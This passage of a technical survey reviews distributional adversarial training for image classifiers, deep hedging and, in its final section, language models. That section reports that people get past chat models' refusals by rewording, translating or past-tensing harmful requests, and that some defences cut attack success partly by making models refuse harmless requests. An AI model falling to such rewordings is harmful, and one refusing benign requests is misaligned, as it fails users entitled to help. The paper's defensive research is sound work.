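That difference is also the basis of the main objection to distributional budgets. A limit of 8/255 is usually meant to keep people from noticing the change. A shared budget limits only the average change, so the adversary may alter some images visibly. It is also unclear who would face such a budget. Someone who wants to get one photograph past a filter can't use budget left over from other people's photographs.

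The visible changes are fairly mild, at least in these tests. On the ResNet-18, the $W_2$ attack flips at least 30.35% of the test images that AutoAttack can't flip, measured as a share of the whole test set. The mean squared movement over the whole dataset is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the root-mean-square movement of those images is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{0.3035}\approx1.8\varepsilon$, or 14.5/255. That is less than 6% of the range of pixel values. Under $W_1$, a similar calculation gives an average of at most 2.3ε, or about 19/255. Some individual images may move up to 4ε, the limit of the search.

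A more ambitious reply is that the budget ε measures how far the source of the data might drift after training, rather than describing an attacker. Sinha and colleagues write about perturbing the underlying data distribution, and Bai and colleagues contrast their threat models with a uniform bound on every input. If the drift came from a new camera, it might blur some pictures badly and barely affect others, and nobody would require every change to be invisible.

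This is a reasonable use for a distributional budget, but pixel distance fits it poorly. Making every pixel brighter by 0.1 moves an image by 25.5/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, more than three times the usual budget, although this should hardly affect a good classifier. The worst distributions inside the ball consist of images with noise chosen to fool the classifier, which no camera would produce. Accuracy under WDA at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence about performance with a new camera. The best evidence for the reply is still the cart-pole experiment of Sinha and colleagues, where training against shifted states helped when the physics changed.

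The choice of ε is a problem on either view. The tests take 8/255 from pointwise research, where it stands for imperceptibility, but an average perturbation of 8/255 doesn't imply that the changes are imperceptible. Someone interested in drift could instead set the budget to the distance between two real datasets, measured in a space where distance reflects meaningful differences.

Someone interested in attackers can use the linear program as a compromise, discarding every candidate beyond a chosen distance. This caps the change to any single image while keeping the budget shared. With a cap of 4, the adversary facing the four images can no longer attack the one at distance 6, and accuracy is 25% instead of 17.4%. Reporting accuracy at several caps would show how much of an attack's success depends on a few large changes.

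## Adversaries that learn a transport map

Most attacks in the earlier sections search for a new destination for each image separately. An adversary can instead train a single function $T$, called a transport map, that turns any input into its altered version. Once trained, the map handles new data without another search. ADT's amortised generators did something similar inside a pointwise ball. The maps in this section may move an input any distance at a price of γ per unit of squared distance, as in the penalised objective of Sinha and colleagues:

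$$\max_T\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(T(z);\theta)-\gamma\|T(z)-z\|^2\big].$$

If $T$ can be any function, this gives the same answer as solving the penalised problem for each image, because $T$ can send every image to its own worst point. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for deep networks, so the choice of method matters. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best map has a geometric property and uses it to improve the adversary.

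### Swapping destinations

Suppose a map sends two data points on a line, at 0 and 1, to 3 and 2 respectively. The squared distances are 9 and 1, a total of 10. If the points swap destinations, the squared distances are 4 and 4, a total of 8. The altered dataset is {2, 3} either way, so the loss is the same, but the original map's transport cost is 2 higher than necessary.

A map is cyclically monotone if no reshuffling of destinations, among any number of data points, lowers the total cost:

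$$\sum_i\|z_i-T(z_i)\|^2\ \le\ \sum_i\|z_i-T(z_{\sigma(i)})\|^2\quad\text{for every permutation }\sigma.$$

The proof that the best map has this property is short. For each $z_i$, the point $T(z_i)$ maximises the loss minus the penalty, so it scores at least as well as any other data point's destination would:

$$\ell(T(z_i))-\gamma\|T(z_i)-z_i\|^2\ \ge\ \ell(T(z_{\sigma(i)}))-\gamma\|T(z_{\sigma(i)})-z_i\|^2.$$

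When we add these up over all $i$, both sides contain the same losses in a different order, so the losses cancel and leave the inequality above. The argument doesn't need a concave objective, and it works for a finite dataset.

The Monge gap measures the waste as the average squared distance that the map moves the data, minus the squared $W_2$ distance between the original and the altered data. In the example, the gap is $5-4=1$. A map with gap $M$ falls short of the best possible score by at least $\gamma M$. But a small gap doesn't mean the adversary is strong, since a map that leaves every image in place has a gap of zero.

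The cancellation also assumes that all data points share one loss function, which isn't true of labelled images whose labels stay fixed. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs at 0.5 on a line, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 1. A strong adversary moves the cat to 0.6 and the dog to 0.4. Swapping these destinations would lower the total squared distance from 0.72 to 0.32, but the classifier would then classify both correctly. In classification, the theorem therefore applies only within each class.

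### Where gradient ascent breaks the rule

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call the inner loop of Sinha and colleagues "particle ascent" when it is run with a γ that may be too small to make the objective concave. On one-dimensional data, particle ascent never reverses the order of two points. If two particles met, the loss would push both equally, but the penalty would pull each towards its own starting point and so separate them in their original order.

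This can fail in two dimensions. The paper's example sets γ = 3 and uses a loss with two horizontally stretched bumps, one of height 200 around (6, 2) and one of height 500 around (−6, −2). Gradient ascent takes the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) on the lower bump, and the point (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00) on the higher one. The squared distances add up to 36.6, and swapping the destinations would reduce the total to 28.0.

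This cannot happen if γ is large enough to make the objective concave. For a neural network, however, such a γ would keep the altered images so close to the originals that training would hardly differ from ordinary training.

### Sharing destinations within a batch

Multi-start particle ascent (MPA) lets the data points in a batch try each other's destinations. The pool of destinations starts out as the original data points, and each round has two steps:

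1. For each data point, score every destination in the pool by its loss minus that data point's own penalty, and switch to the best one.
2. Run gradient ascent from there.

After the last round, MPA repeats step 1. No data point can then gain by taking another's destination, so the map is cyclically monotone on the batch. In the two-bump example, both points first jump to (1, −1) and then climb the higher bump.

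With enough data points in the batch, MPA provably gets arbitrarily close to the best map for any γ, because almost every worst point will have a data point near it. But for normally distributed data in $m$ dimensions, the batch size in the theorem grows like the tolerance to the power $-m/2$. A CIFAR-10 image has $m=3072$, so halving the tolerance multiplies the batch size by $2^{1536}$, or about $10^{462}$. The CIFAR-10 experiments use batches of 256. With small batches, MPA can do worse than particle ascent, because the first jump may lead away from a better peak.

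### Maps from convex functions

The paper's other method makes the map cyclically monotone by construction. A map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or a subgradient, where the function has kinks). On a line, for example, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the map never reverses the order of two points. The gradient of $\|z\|^2/2$ is $z$, which is the identity map.

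An input-convex neural network (ICNN) has a single output $\psi$ that is convex in its input. To ensure this, the weights between hidden layers must be positive, and the activation functions must be convex and nondecreasing. Direct connections from the input to each layer can have either sign. In ICNN-DRO, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues add a quadratic term, whose main part is $\tfrac12z^\top A^\top Az$, and use $T=\nabla\psi$ as the map. Training alternates several ascent steps on the map's weights with one descent step on the classifier.

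This guarantees cyclical monotonicity, but the ascent may still stop at a weak adversary. A convergence theorem bounds the gap between the trained model's worst-case loss and the lowest possible worst-case loss. The bound is the adversary's average error plus a term that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of training steps. The theorem requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which rules out deep classifiers.

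### Results on images

The main experiment takes a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and trains it adversarially for another 50 epochs at γ = 30. The attacks have $\ell_2$ radius 0.5. The "unconstrained map" replaces the ICNN with an ordinary network of the same depth and width. The corrupted images contain noise, blur, weather effects and similar changes.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Corrupted | Time (s) |
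|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | 81.92% | not given |
| PGD | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 79.89% | 659 |
| Particle ascent | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 79.20% | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00% | 53.12% | 49.61% | 79.41% | 6,241 |
| Sampler of Xu and Zhu | 91.03% | 53.28% | 50.37% | 81.10% | 6,396 |
| Unconstrained map | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 77.26% | 11,051 |
| MPA | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 83.23% | 3,612 |
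| ICNN-DRO | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 82.77% | 4,037 |

Under AutoAttack, ICNN-DRO scored 7.5 points higher than PGD training, and its clean accuracy was also higher. Lowering γ from 60 to 30 in stages during training raised its AutoAttack result to 58.92%. ICNN-DRO scored 82.56% on CIFAR-10.1 and 80.12% on CIFAR-10.2, two newly collected test sets. It beat the other robust methods on both, but ordinary training scored higher, with 87.12% and 83.14%.

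ICNN-DRO training takes about six times as long as PGD training and three times as long as particle ascent. The main text gives these times as training totals, but the appendix gives them as times per epoch on four A100 GPUs. If the appendix is right, 50 epochs of ICNN-DRO take 56 hours.

All these networks are weak by current standards. The RobustBench networks that Bai and colleagues attacked averaged 75.78% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same $\ell_2$ radius. Many of them are larger or use extra data, but a gap of 25 points suggests that the PGD baseline was trained against a poor attack, so the gains may not carry over to a well-tuned baseline.

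The trained map works on new data. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues applied one to 9,085 test images and fed the results, unchanged, to other networks. Accuracy fell by 39 to 56 points on four other ResNet-18s and by 25 to 40 points on four vision transformers. It fell by only 18 points on the network trained against the map.

The map's capacity depends mostly on the number of rows in $A$. With four hidden layers of 64 units, accuracy under PGD rose from 47.56% with 16 rows to 58.11% with 512. With one or two rows, the hidden layers contributed less than a tenth as much to the map as the quadratic term, so the map was close to a linear transformation of the image. The reported parameter counts rise by exactly 3,072 per row, which implies that the map takes the pixels as input but not the label.

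### Whether the geometry explains the gain

The paper attributes its gains to cyclical monotonicity, but a simple calculation not in the paper makes this doubtful for images. Under particle ascent, the estimated Monge gap was 0.0008. At γ = 30, eliminating that gap would improve the adversary's score by only 30 × 0.0008 = 0.024. For comparison, a prediction that gives two classes equal probability has a loss of 0.69.

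Even that gap may be mostly estimation error. If no image moves further than $r$ and all images are at least $2r$ apart, each image is at least $r$ from every other image's destination, so swapping destinations cannot lower the transport cost. PGD training uses $r=0.5$, and nearly all pairs of distinct CIFAR-10 photographs are more than 1 apart, since a closer pair would differ by under 0.018 per pixel value (root mean square). The gap for PGD should therefore be practically zero, but the paper reports 0.0008 for it too. Its estimator, which uses a Sinkhorn divergence, can only overstate the gap.

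The same distances should stop MPA from switching destinations. Switching to a destination 5 units away would add a penalty of $30\times25=750$, far more than any realistic rise in cross-entropy. Unless the code measures distance on another scale, MPA on CIFAR-10 is particle ascent with 30 steps instead of 20 and different step sizes. These differences may explain its 5.6-point lead, although step sizes were tuned for every method. Running MPA without switching would show whether switching contributes to the lead.

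### Regression and control

Sharing destinations makes more sense in low dimensions, where a batch can cover the space. The regression test fits ten weights by least squares to equations that depend on one uncertain number $z$. The training data are ten values of $z$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and the test range is up to eleven times as wide. Every method gets 3,000 ascent steps at γ = 0.1. ICNN-DRO had the lowest test loss, followed closely by MPA. Particle ascent is already cyclically monotone in one dimension, so MPA's advantage over it must come from the shared starting points.

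Another test trains a linear classifier on 512 features extracted from each CIFAR-10 image. ICNN-DRO did slightly better than the unconstrained map at most attack strengths. It also kept its clean accuracy, while the unconstrained map lost a good deal of its own. MPA had the second-smallest Monge gap but was not the second-best method.

The largest gains were on the cart-pole task, where the adversary changes the pole's mass and length within allowed ranges. The table shows the average number of steps (maximum 1,000) before the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, at γ = 1. The three altered environments lie outside the training range.

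| Training | Original | Heavier pole | Shorter pole | Stronger gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 186 | 179 | 156 | 158 |
| Particle ascent | 342 | 279 | 236 | 238 |
| PGD | 345 | 286 | 240 | 244 |
| Sampler of Xu and Zhu | 435 | 338 | 276 | 287 |
| MPA | 570 | 426 | 342 | 340 |
| ICNN-DRO | 829 | 725 | 562 | 473 |

ICNN-DRO also came first, and MPA second, at γ = 0.1 and 0.5. But the ordinary agent fails early even in the original environment, where Sinha and colleagues' ordinary agent lasted almost the full 400 steps. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning the basic task better, more than from robustness to altered physics. Transport waste can't explain the gain, because the loss counts time steps and the penalty for crossing the whole box is only 2, so the adversary can choose almost any physics. A better search for the worst physics is a more likely reason.

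### FlowDRO: the map as a continuous flow

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, had already trained a transport map as an adversary. They wanted a worst-case distribution with a smooth density, because the usual solutions consist of isolated points, and a robust detector built from these can't classify any other point. Finding the points can also require a linear program with about $n^2$ variables for $n$ data points, or 25 million for 5,000 images.

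The FlowDRO method moves each input along a path in continuous time. A neural network gives the velocity at every position and time, and following that velocity from start to finish turns an image into its altered version. The flow consists of several blocks, which FlowDRO trains one after another by gradient descent. Because the flow does not depend on particular training images, applying it to new ones produces samples from the worst-case distribution.

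The theory assumes that the data distribution has a density. Brenier's theorem then guarantees an optimal transport map from it to any other distribution, so searching over maps is equivalent to searching over distributions. This equivalence holds for the optimal map, which the trained flow only approximates. The network's form doesn't enforce cyclical monotonicity, a property of the optimal map. Neither a continuous flow nor the smooth ICNN can reproduce the jumps that the optimal map may make where two destinations score equally. The largest images Xu and colleagues tried were from CIFAR-10, where they used the flow to attack an already trained classifier and compared it with pointwise attacks.

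### Generative DRO: a generator under a Sinkhorn budget

Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make the adversary a generative model, so it can only choose distributions that such a model can produce. Their setting is decision-making. A pretrained generator predicts outcomes in a given situation, such as demand for a product, and a planner chooses a decision $w$ using samples from it. The adversary is a second generator with parameters $\psi$ and output distribution $Q_\psi$, and the problem is

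$$\min_w\ \max_{\psi:\ S_\kappa(Q_\psi,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q_\psi}\big[f(w,Y)\big],$$

where $P$ is the original generator's distribution and $f$ is the cost of the decision. The Sinkhorn divergence $S_\kappa$ is an entropy-smoothed transport cost, corrected so that it is zero when the two distributions are equal. It approaches $W_2^2$ as the entropy weight κ goes to zero, so ρ corresponds to $\varepsilon^2$.

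This adversary maps random numbers to outcomes instead of altering existing data points. The budget compares two sets of samples without pairing them, so the original generator can be a black box. Training alternates ascent steps on ψ with updates to a learned penalty, much as in UDR, and then takes a descent step on the decision.

If the cost changes at a limited rate with the outcome, the theory bounds how much any allowed generator can change the expected cost. The bound shrinks to zero as ρ does, but the theorem gives no formula for it and covers only distributions that the adversary's family of generators can produce. The search for the worst generator is approximate, because the problem isn't concave and the algorithm generally finds only a nearly stationary point.

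Zhang and colleagues report 60% less regret in inventory decisions for rare situations and 50% fewer collisions in a navigation task where the SocialGAN model predicts people's movements. Both figures compare the robust decisions with decisions made as if the original generator were accurate, so they don't show how much the generative adversary improves on a simpler robust method.

### Exact best responses for simpler losses

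Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, give up deep networks to guarantee global optimality. Their method requires a loss that is the maximum of $K$ functions, each convex in the decision and concave in the data. The hinge loss of a linear classifier has this form, with $K=2$.

For such losses, finding the worst distribution reduces to dividing the transport budget among $N$ data points. Let $V_i(b)$ be the highest loss that data point $i$ can reach with budget $b$. The algorithm sets a penalty $\lambda$ per unit of budget and finds, for each data point separately, the $b$ that maximizes $V_i(b) - \lambda b$. It raises $\lambda$ if the data points together use too much budget and lowers $\lambda$ if they use too little. The running time grows in proportion to $N$ and $K^2$, and only slowly with the required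 accuracy.

Each data point may be split between two destinations. A final sorting step reduces the total number of destinations to at most $N+1$, so at most one data point remains split. This is the same greedy allocation that Le and colleagues use to count errors under a shared budget.

In each round of training, the adversary chooses a distribution as its best response to the current decision, and the decision-maker then takes a gradient step against that distribution. After $T$ rounds, the average decision and average distribution are close to an equilibrium. The remaining gap is at most the adversary's error plus the decision-maker's average regret, and this regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ for projected gradient steps.

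The averaged distribution can have up to $T(N+1)$ points, but a further optimisation step reduces this to $N+n+1$ for a decision with $n$ parameters. With 10,000 data points and 100 parameters, that is 10,101 points. Chen and colleagues also prove that some problems need this many points, and report that their algorithms significantly outperform leading solvers applied to the standard reformulations. The method does not learn a map, so it has to search again when given new data.

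## Uses outside image classification: hedging and language models

A shared budget is easier to justify in finance than for photographs. A trading strategy learned from one set of price histories has to work on another, and its owner cares about the overall result, not each price history separately.

### Hedging with a neural network

A bank that sells a call option on a share owes the buyer the amount by which the share's price exceeds an agreed level on a set date. If the level is 100 and the share ends at 110, the bank owes 10. Half a share bought at 100 would earn back 5 of that. Hedging means trading in this way to offset the risk of a contract. In deep hedging, which Hans Buehler and colleagues introduced in 2019, a neural network looks at the market so far and chooses the holding $h_t$ for each trading day $t$. With $S_t$ for the share price and $p_0$ for the price of the option, the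 bank's profit is

$$\text{profit}=p_0+\sum_t h_t\,(S_{t+1}-S_t)-\text{payoff}.$$

The network trains on simulated or historical price paths, so the main danger is that future prices follow a different distribution.

Banks worry most about bad outcomes, so a common objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. One can write CVaR at level $\alpha$ as an ordinary expected loss with one extra trainable number $\omega$:

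$$\ell=\omega+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max(-\text{profit}-\omega,\,0).$$

The problem then has the same form as image classification, with price paths in place of images, and the same attacks apply.

### A budget and a direction for every path

He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, measure the distance between two paths by the largest price change on any date, and limit the average over all paths with a Wasserstein budget ε. They first adapt W-PGD, which moves each path according to the steepness of its loss. Their second attack separates how far a path moves from where it moves:

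$$\hat S_n=S_n+b_nv_n,\qquad \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N b_n^{\,p}=\varepsilon^p.$$

Here $b_n\ge0$ is the budget of path $n$, and $v_n$ is its direction, with one entry between −1 and 1 for each date. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute how fast the loss rises as $b_n$ grows. Call this $g_n$, and compute Υ from it as in W-PGD, with the same $q$.
2. Increase $b_n$ in proportion to $(g_n/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$, and update $v_n$ using the signs of the loss gradient.
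3. Rescale all the moves to meet the total budget.

The printed formula for step 3 uses a maximum where a projection needs a minimum, so it never shrinks the moves. This is presumably a misprint, but an attack coded that way would exceed its budget.

The main tests use the Heston model, a standard simulator in which the volatility of the price also varies at random. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the attack on prices raised the loss from 1.93 to 2.45 at ε = 0.1 and to 8.07 at ε = 0.5. The W-PGD version raised it slightly less, to 7.54 at ε = 0.5. Assuming 30-day paths, the paper's covariance figures imply that prices typically move by about 1 per day, so at ε = 0.1 an average shift of a tenth of a typical daily move raised the loss by 27%. For ε below 0.1, the attack changed the autocorrelation of the paths by less than 0.005, so a routine comparison of simulated and real prices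 might miss it.

He and colleagues don't report results for a network trained against a pointwise attack, so it is unclear how much sharing the budget across paths contributes. A rough calculation suggests it should matter more here than for images. If CVaR covers the worst 5% of paths, small changes to the other 95% don't affect the loss, and a $W_2$ adversary can use its whole budget on the worst 5%. If those paths are equally sensitive, it moves each by $\sqrt{20}\,\varepsilon\approx4.5\varepsilon$ and raises the loss about 4.5 times as fast as a pointwise adversary.

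### Training with few paths or the wrong simulator

Training starts with ordinary paths, then alternates between 20 attack steps and an update of the network. The training objective is the loss summed over attacked paths plus α times the loss summed over the original paths, where α is 0, 1 or 10. Validation data determine α and ε. Under an attack with ε = 0.5, a network trained at ε = 0.1 had a loss of 4.32, about half that of the ordinary network. Without an attack, its loss was 1.98, slightly higher than the ordinary network's.

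The next table shows the average loss on a million new paths from the same simulator.

| Training paths | Ordinary training | Attacks on prices | Attacks on prices and variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.21 | 2.96 | 2.86 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.53 | 2.55 |
| 20,000 | 2.20 | 2.13 | 2.11 |
| 50,000 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 100,000 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The gain was large with 5,000 paths but vanished with 100,000. The best ε for attacks on prices also fell, from 0.3 to 0.01. This agrees with the theory, since a larger sample is closer to the true distribution and a smaller ball should cover the difference. With the simpler Black–Scholes simulator, which has constant volatility, the gain was tiny even at 5,000 paths (2.411 against 2.414).

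If the simulator is correct, generating more paths is better than adversarial training. Ordinary training on 20,000 paths beat adversarial training on 10,000, and adversarial training takes about ten times as much computation. Adversarial training is more useful when real data are scarce or the simulator is wrong.

In one experiment on the second case, the researchers fitted a simulator to the share prices of five large American companies, trained on paths with fixed parameters, and tested on paths whose parameters varied. Even with 100,000 training paths, adversarial training lowered the loss by 7% to 21%, depending on the company.

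Another test used real prices from March 2020 to September 2021, a period that began with the pandemic crash. Adversarial training reduced the loss for all five companies, by between 8% and 42%. But when the training simulator already varied its parameters, adversarial training made the results 1% to 5% worse. The 300 test paths come from overlapping 30-day windows, so they contain only about a dozen independent periods.

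### Two budgets for a changing market

*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to markets that keep changing. Its adversary, WRAP, has one budget, ε, for moving paths and another, τ, for changing their weights. ARMOR also moves and reweights paths, but it limits the total of the two changes.

For small budgets, with a Kullback–Leibler limit on the reweighting, the worst expected loss is approximately

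$$\bar L+\varepsilon\,\Upsilon+\sqrt{2\tau}\,\sigma,$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss and σ is the standard deviation of the losses across paths. Suppose two equally weighted paths have losses of 1 and 3, so that $\bar L=2$ and σ = 1. With τ = 0.02 the last term is 0.2. The adversary achieves this by changing the weights to 40% and 60%, which raises the average loss to 2.2.

The attack first shifts weight towards paths with high losses, then moves every path by one step of the first-order rule, using the new weights to calculate the budget. The method can also give recent paths more weight from the start, which makes the training data more relevant but leaves fewer effective observations. Schneider and colleagues derive a radius that accounts for both effects, but in the experiments they chose the attack budgets by validation.

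The main test uses eight consecutive blocks of Heston paths, in which the long-run variance rises steadily from 0.04 to 0.16 and the average return also rises. The first five blocks are for training and the sixth is for validation. The table shows the CVaR over the worst 5% of cases in the last two blocks.

| Training | Equal weights, block 7 | Equal weights, block 8 | Recent paths favoured, block 7 | Recent paths favoured, block 8 |
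|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.95 | 8.99 | 7.74 | 8.71 |
| Reweighting only | 7.24 | 8.13 | 7.10 | 7.92 |
| Moving only | 7.05 | 7.81 | 6.98 | 7.77 |
| Both | 6.64 | 7.27 | 6.60 | 7.22 |

Using both budgets lowered the CVaR in the last block by 19%, and the average profit hardly changed. Also favouring recent paths gained only another 0.05, well within the variation between training runs. With transaction costs of 0.5%, the improvement from both budgets shrank to 6.6%, and moving paths alone no longer helped.

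In a market that didn't change, the improvement was 2.4%, all from moving paths, and validation set τ to zero.

The main test probably favours the method, because the attack mostly makes prices more volatile and in this test the future is more volatile than the past. A test based on real share prices was less favourable. Schneider and colleagues fitted simulators to the same five companies in three periods, trained on 2008–2019 and tested on 2024–2025. With two kinds of training simulator, this gave ten comparisons. WRAP had lower risk than ordinary training in six. In three of the others, validation correctly favoured ordinary training, and in the last WRAP was slightly worse.

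Moving paths alone, which is close to the method of He and colleagues, led to higher risk than ordinary training in nine of the ten comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. The test period may explain the contrast with the results for 2020–2021, since the adversary should help less in calm markets if it mainly prepares a network for volatile ones. Four of the five shares were less volatile in 2024–2025 than in the training period. The exception was Google, where WRAP also had its largest gain, lowering the risk from 0.339 to 0.302.

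### Varied prompts for language models

A chat model learns to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get around this by rewording the request. Adversarial training exposes the model to such altered requests. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) reduces the compute this requires by perturbing the vectors that represent the words, much as PGD perturbs pixels.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that such training covers too few of the ways in which people might phrase a request. A model may withstand an elaborate attack and still fail when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. In their method, DAT, a second language model generates many different wordings, and the trainer perturbs these as in CAT:

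$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\Big[\max_\delta\ \ell(x+\delta;\theta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$G$ is the distribution of generated prompts, and $R$ is a set of ordinary prompts. The second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to those of the original model $\theta_0$.

"Distributional" has a different meaning here, as DAT tries to represent the distribution of real prompts more fully. It does not use a Wasserstein ball, and only the number of attack steps limits the perturbations.

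The table gives the share of 100 harmful behaviours for which at least one of five attacks succeeded. "Helpfulness" is the share of questions that the model answers on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. MixAT is an earlier method that combines CAT with altered text.

| Training | Llama3-8B, attacked | Llama3-8B, helpfulness | Qwen2.5-14B, attacked | Qwen2.5-14B, helpfulness |
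|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66.0% | 100% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 88% | 46.4% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT | 77% | 45.6% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 36% | 46.4% | 18% | 46.4% |

Attacks succeeded less than half as often against models trained with DAT as against those trained with MixAT. DAT made the models substantially less helpful, but to a similar degree as the other methods. On general knowledge and science questions, Llama's scores barely fell, while Qwen's fell by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Generating prompts and perturbing them were both necessary, since training Llama on generated prompts without perturbing them left the attack success rate at 88%.

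Almost all of DAT's advantage comes from one of the five attacks, which uses prompts from the same kind of generator as the training data. On Llama, this attack succeeded for 32% of behaviours after DAT and for 77% after MixAT. None of the other four exceeded 8% after DAT or 4% after MixAT. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the generator-based attack from 54% to 22%, but the test prompts again came from the same kind of generator as the training data. The main results include no translated or past-tense requests, although these motivated the method. A test with wordings from an unrelated source would show whether DAT closes the whole gap or only the part that its generator covers.

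### Reweighting the hardest prompts

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, apply the reweighting half of ARMOR to language models. Their method, WARDEN, keeps the perturbations of CAT and similar methods but gives more weight to prompts with high losses, within a Kullback–Leibler budget. WARDEN is closer to DRO than DAT is, although its adversary can only reweight the perturbed prompts, not move them further. It adds little computation.

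The two versions tested set the strength of the reweighting differently. The next table shows the version with the lower attack success in each case. CAPO, which is related to CAT, trains on preferences between responses.

| Model and base method | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% → 5.6% | 100% → 95% |
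| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |

The first row shows a clear gain with little downside. In the last two rows, the model became safer partly by refusing harmless requests. The other version of WARDEN avoided this on Llama3-8B but lowered attack success only to 4.5%.

These percentages are averages over four attacks on 40 harmful requests, so small differences mean little. The results also depend on the choice of baseline. A publicly released CAT version of Llama3-8B had an attack success rate of 1.3%, compared with 6.3% for the version that Zhang's group retrained, though the released model answered only 85% of harmless requests. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, attack success was lowest at a reweighting budget of about 0.1 and rose at larger budgets, perhaps because training then concentrated on too few prompts.
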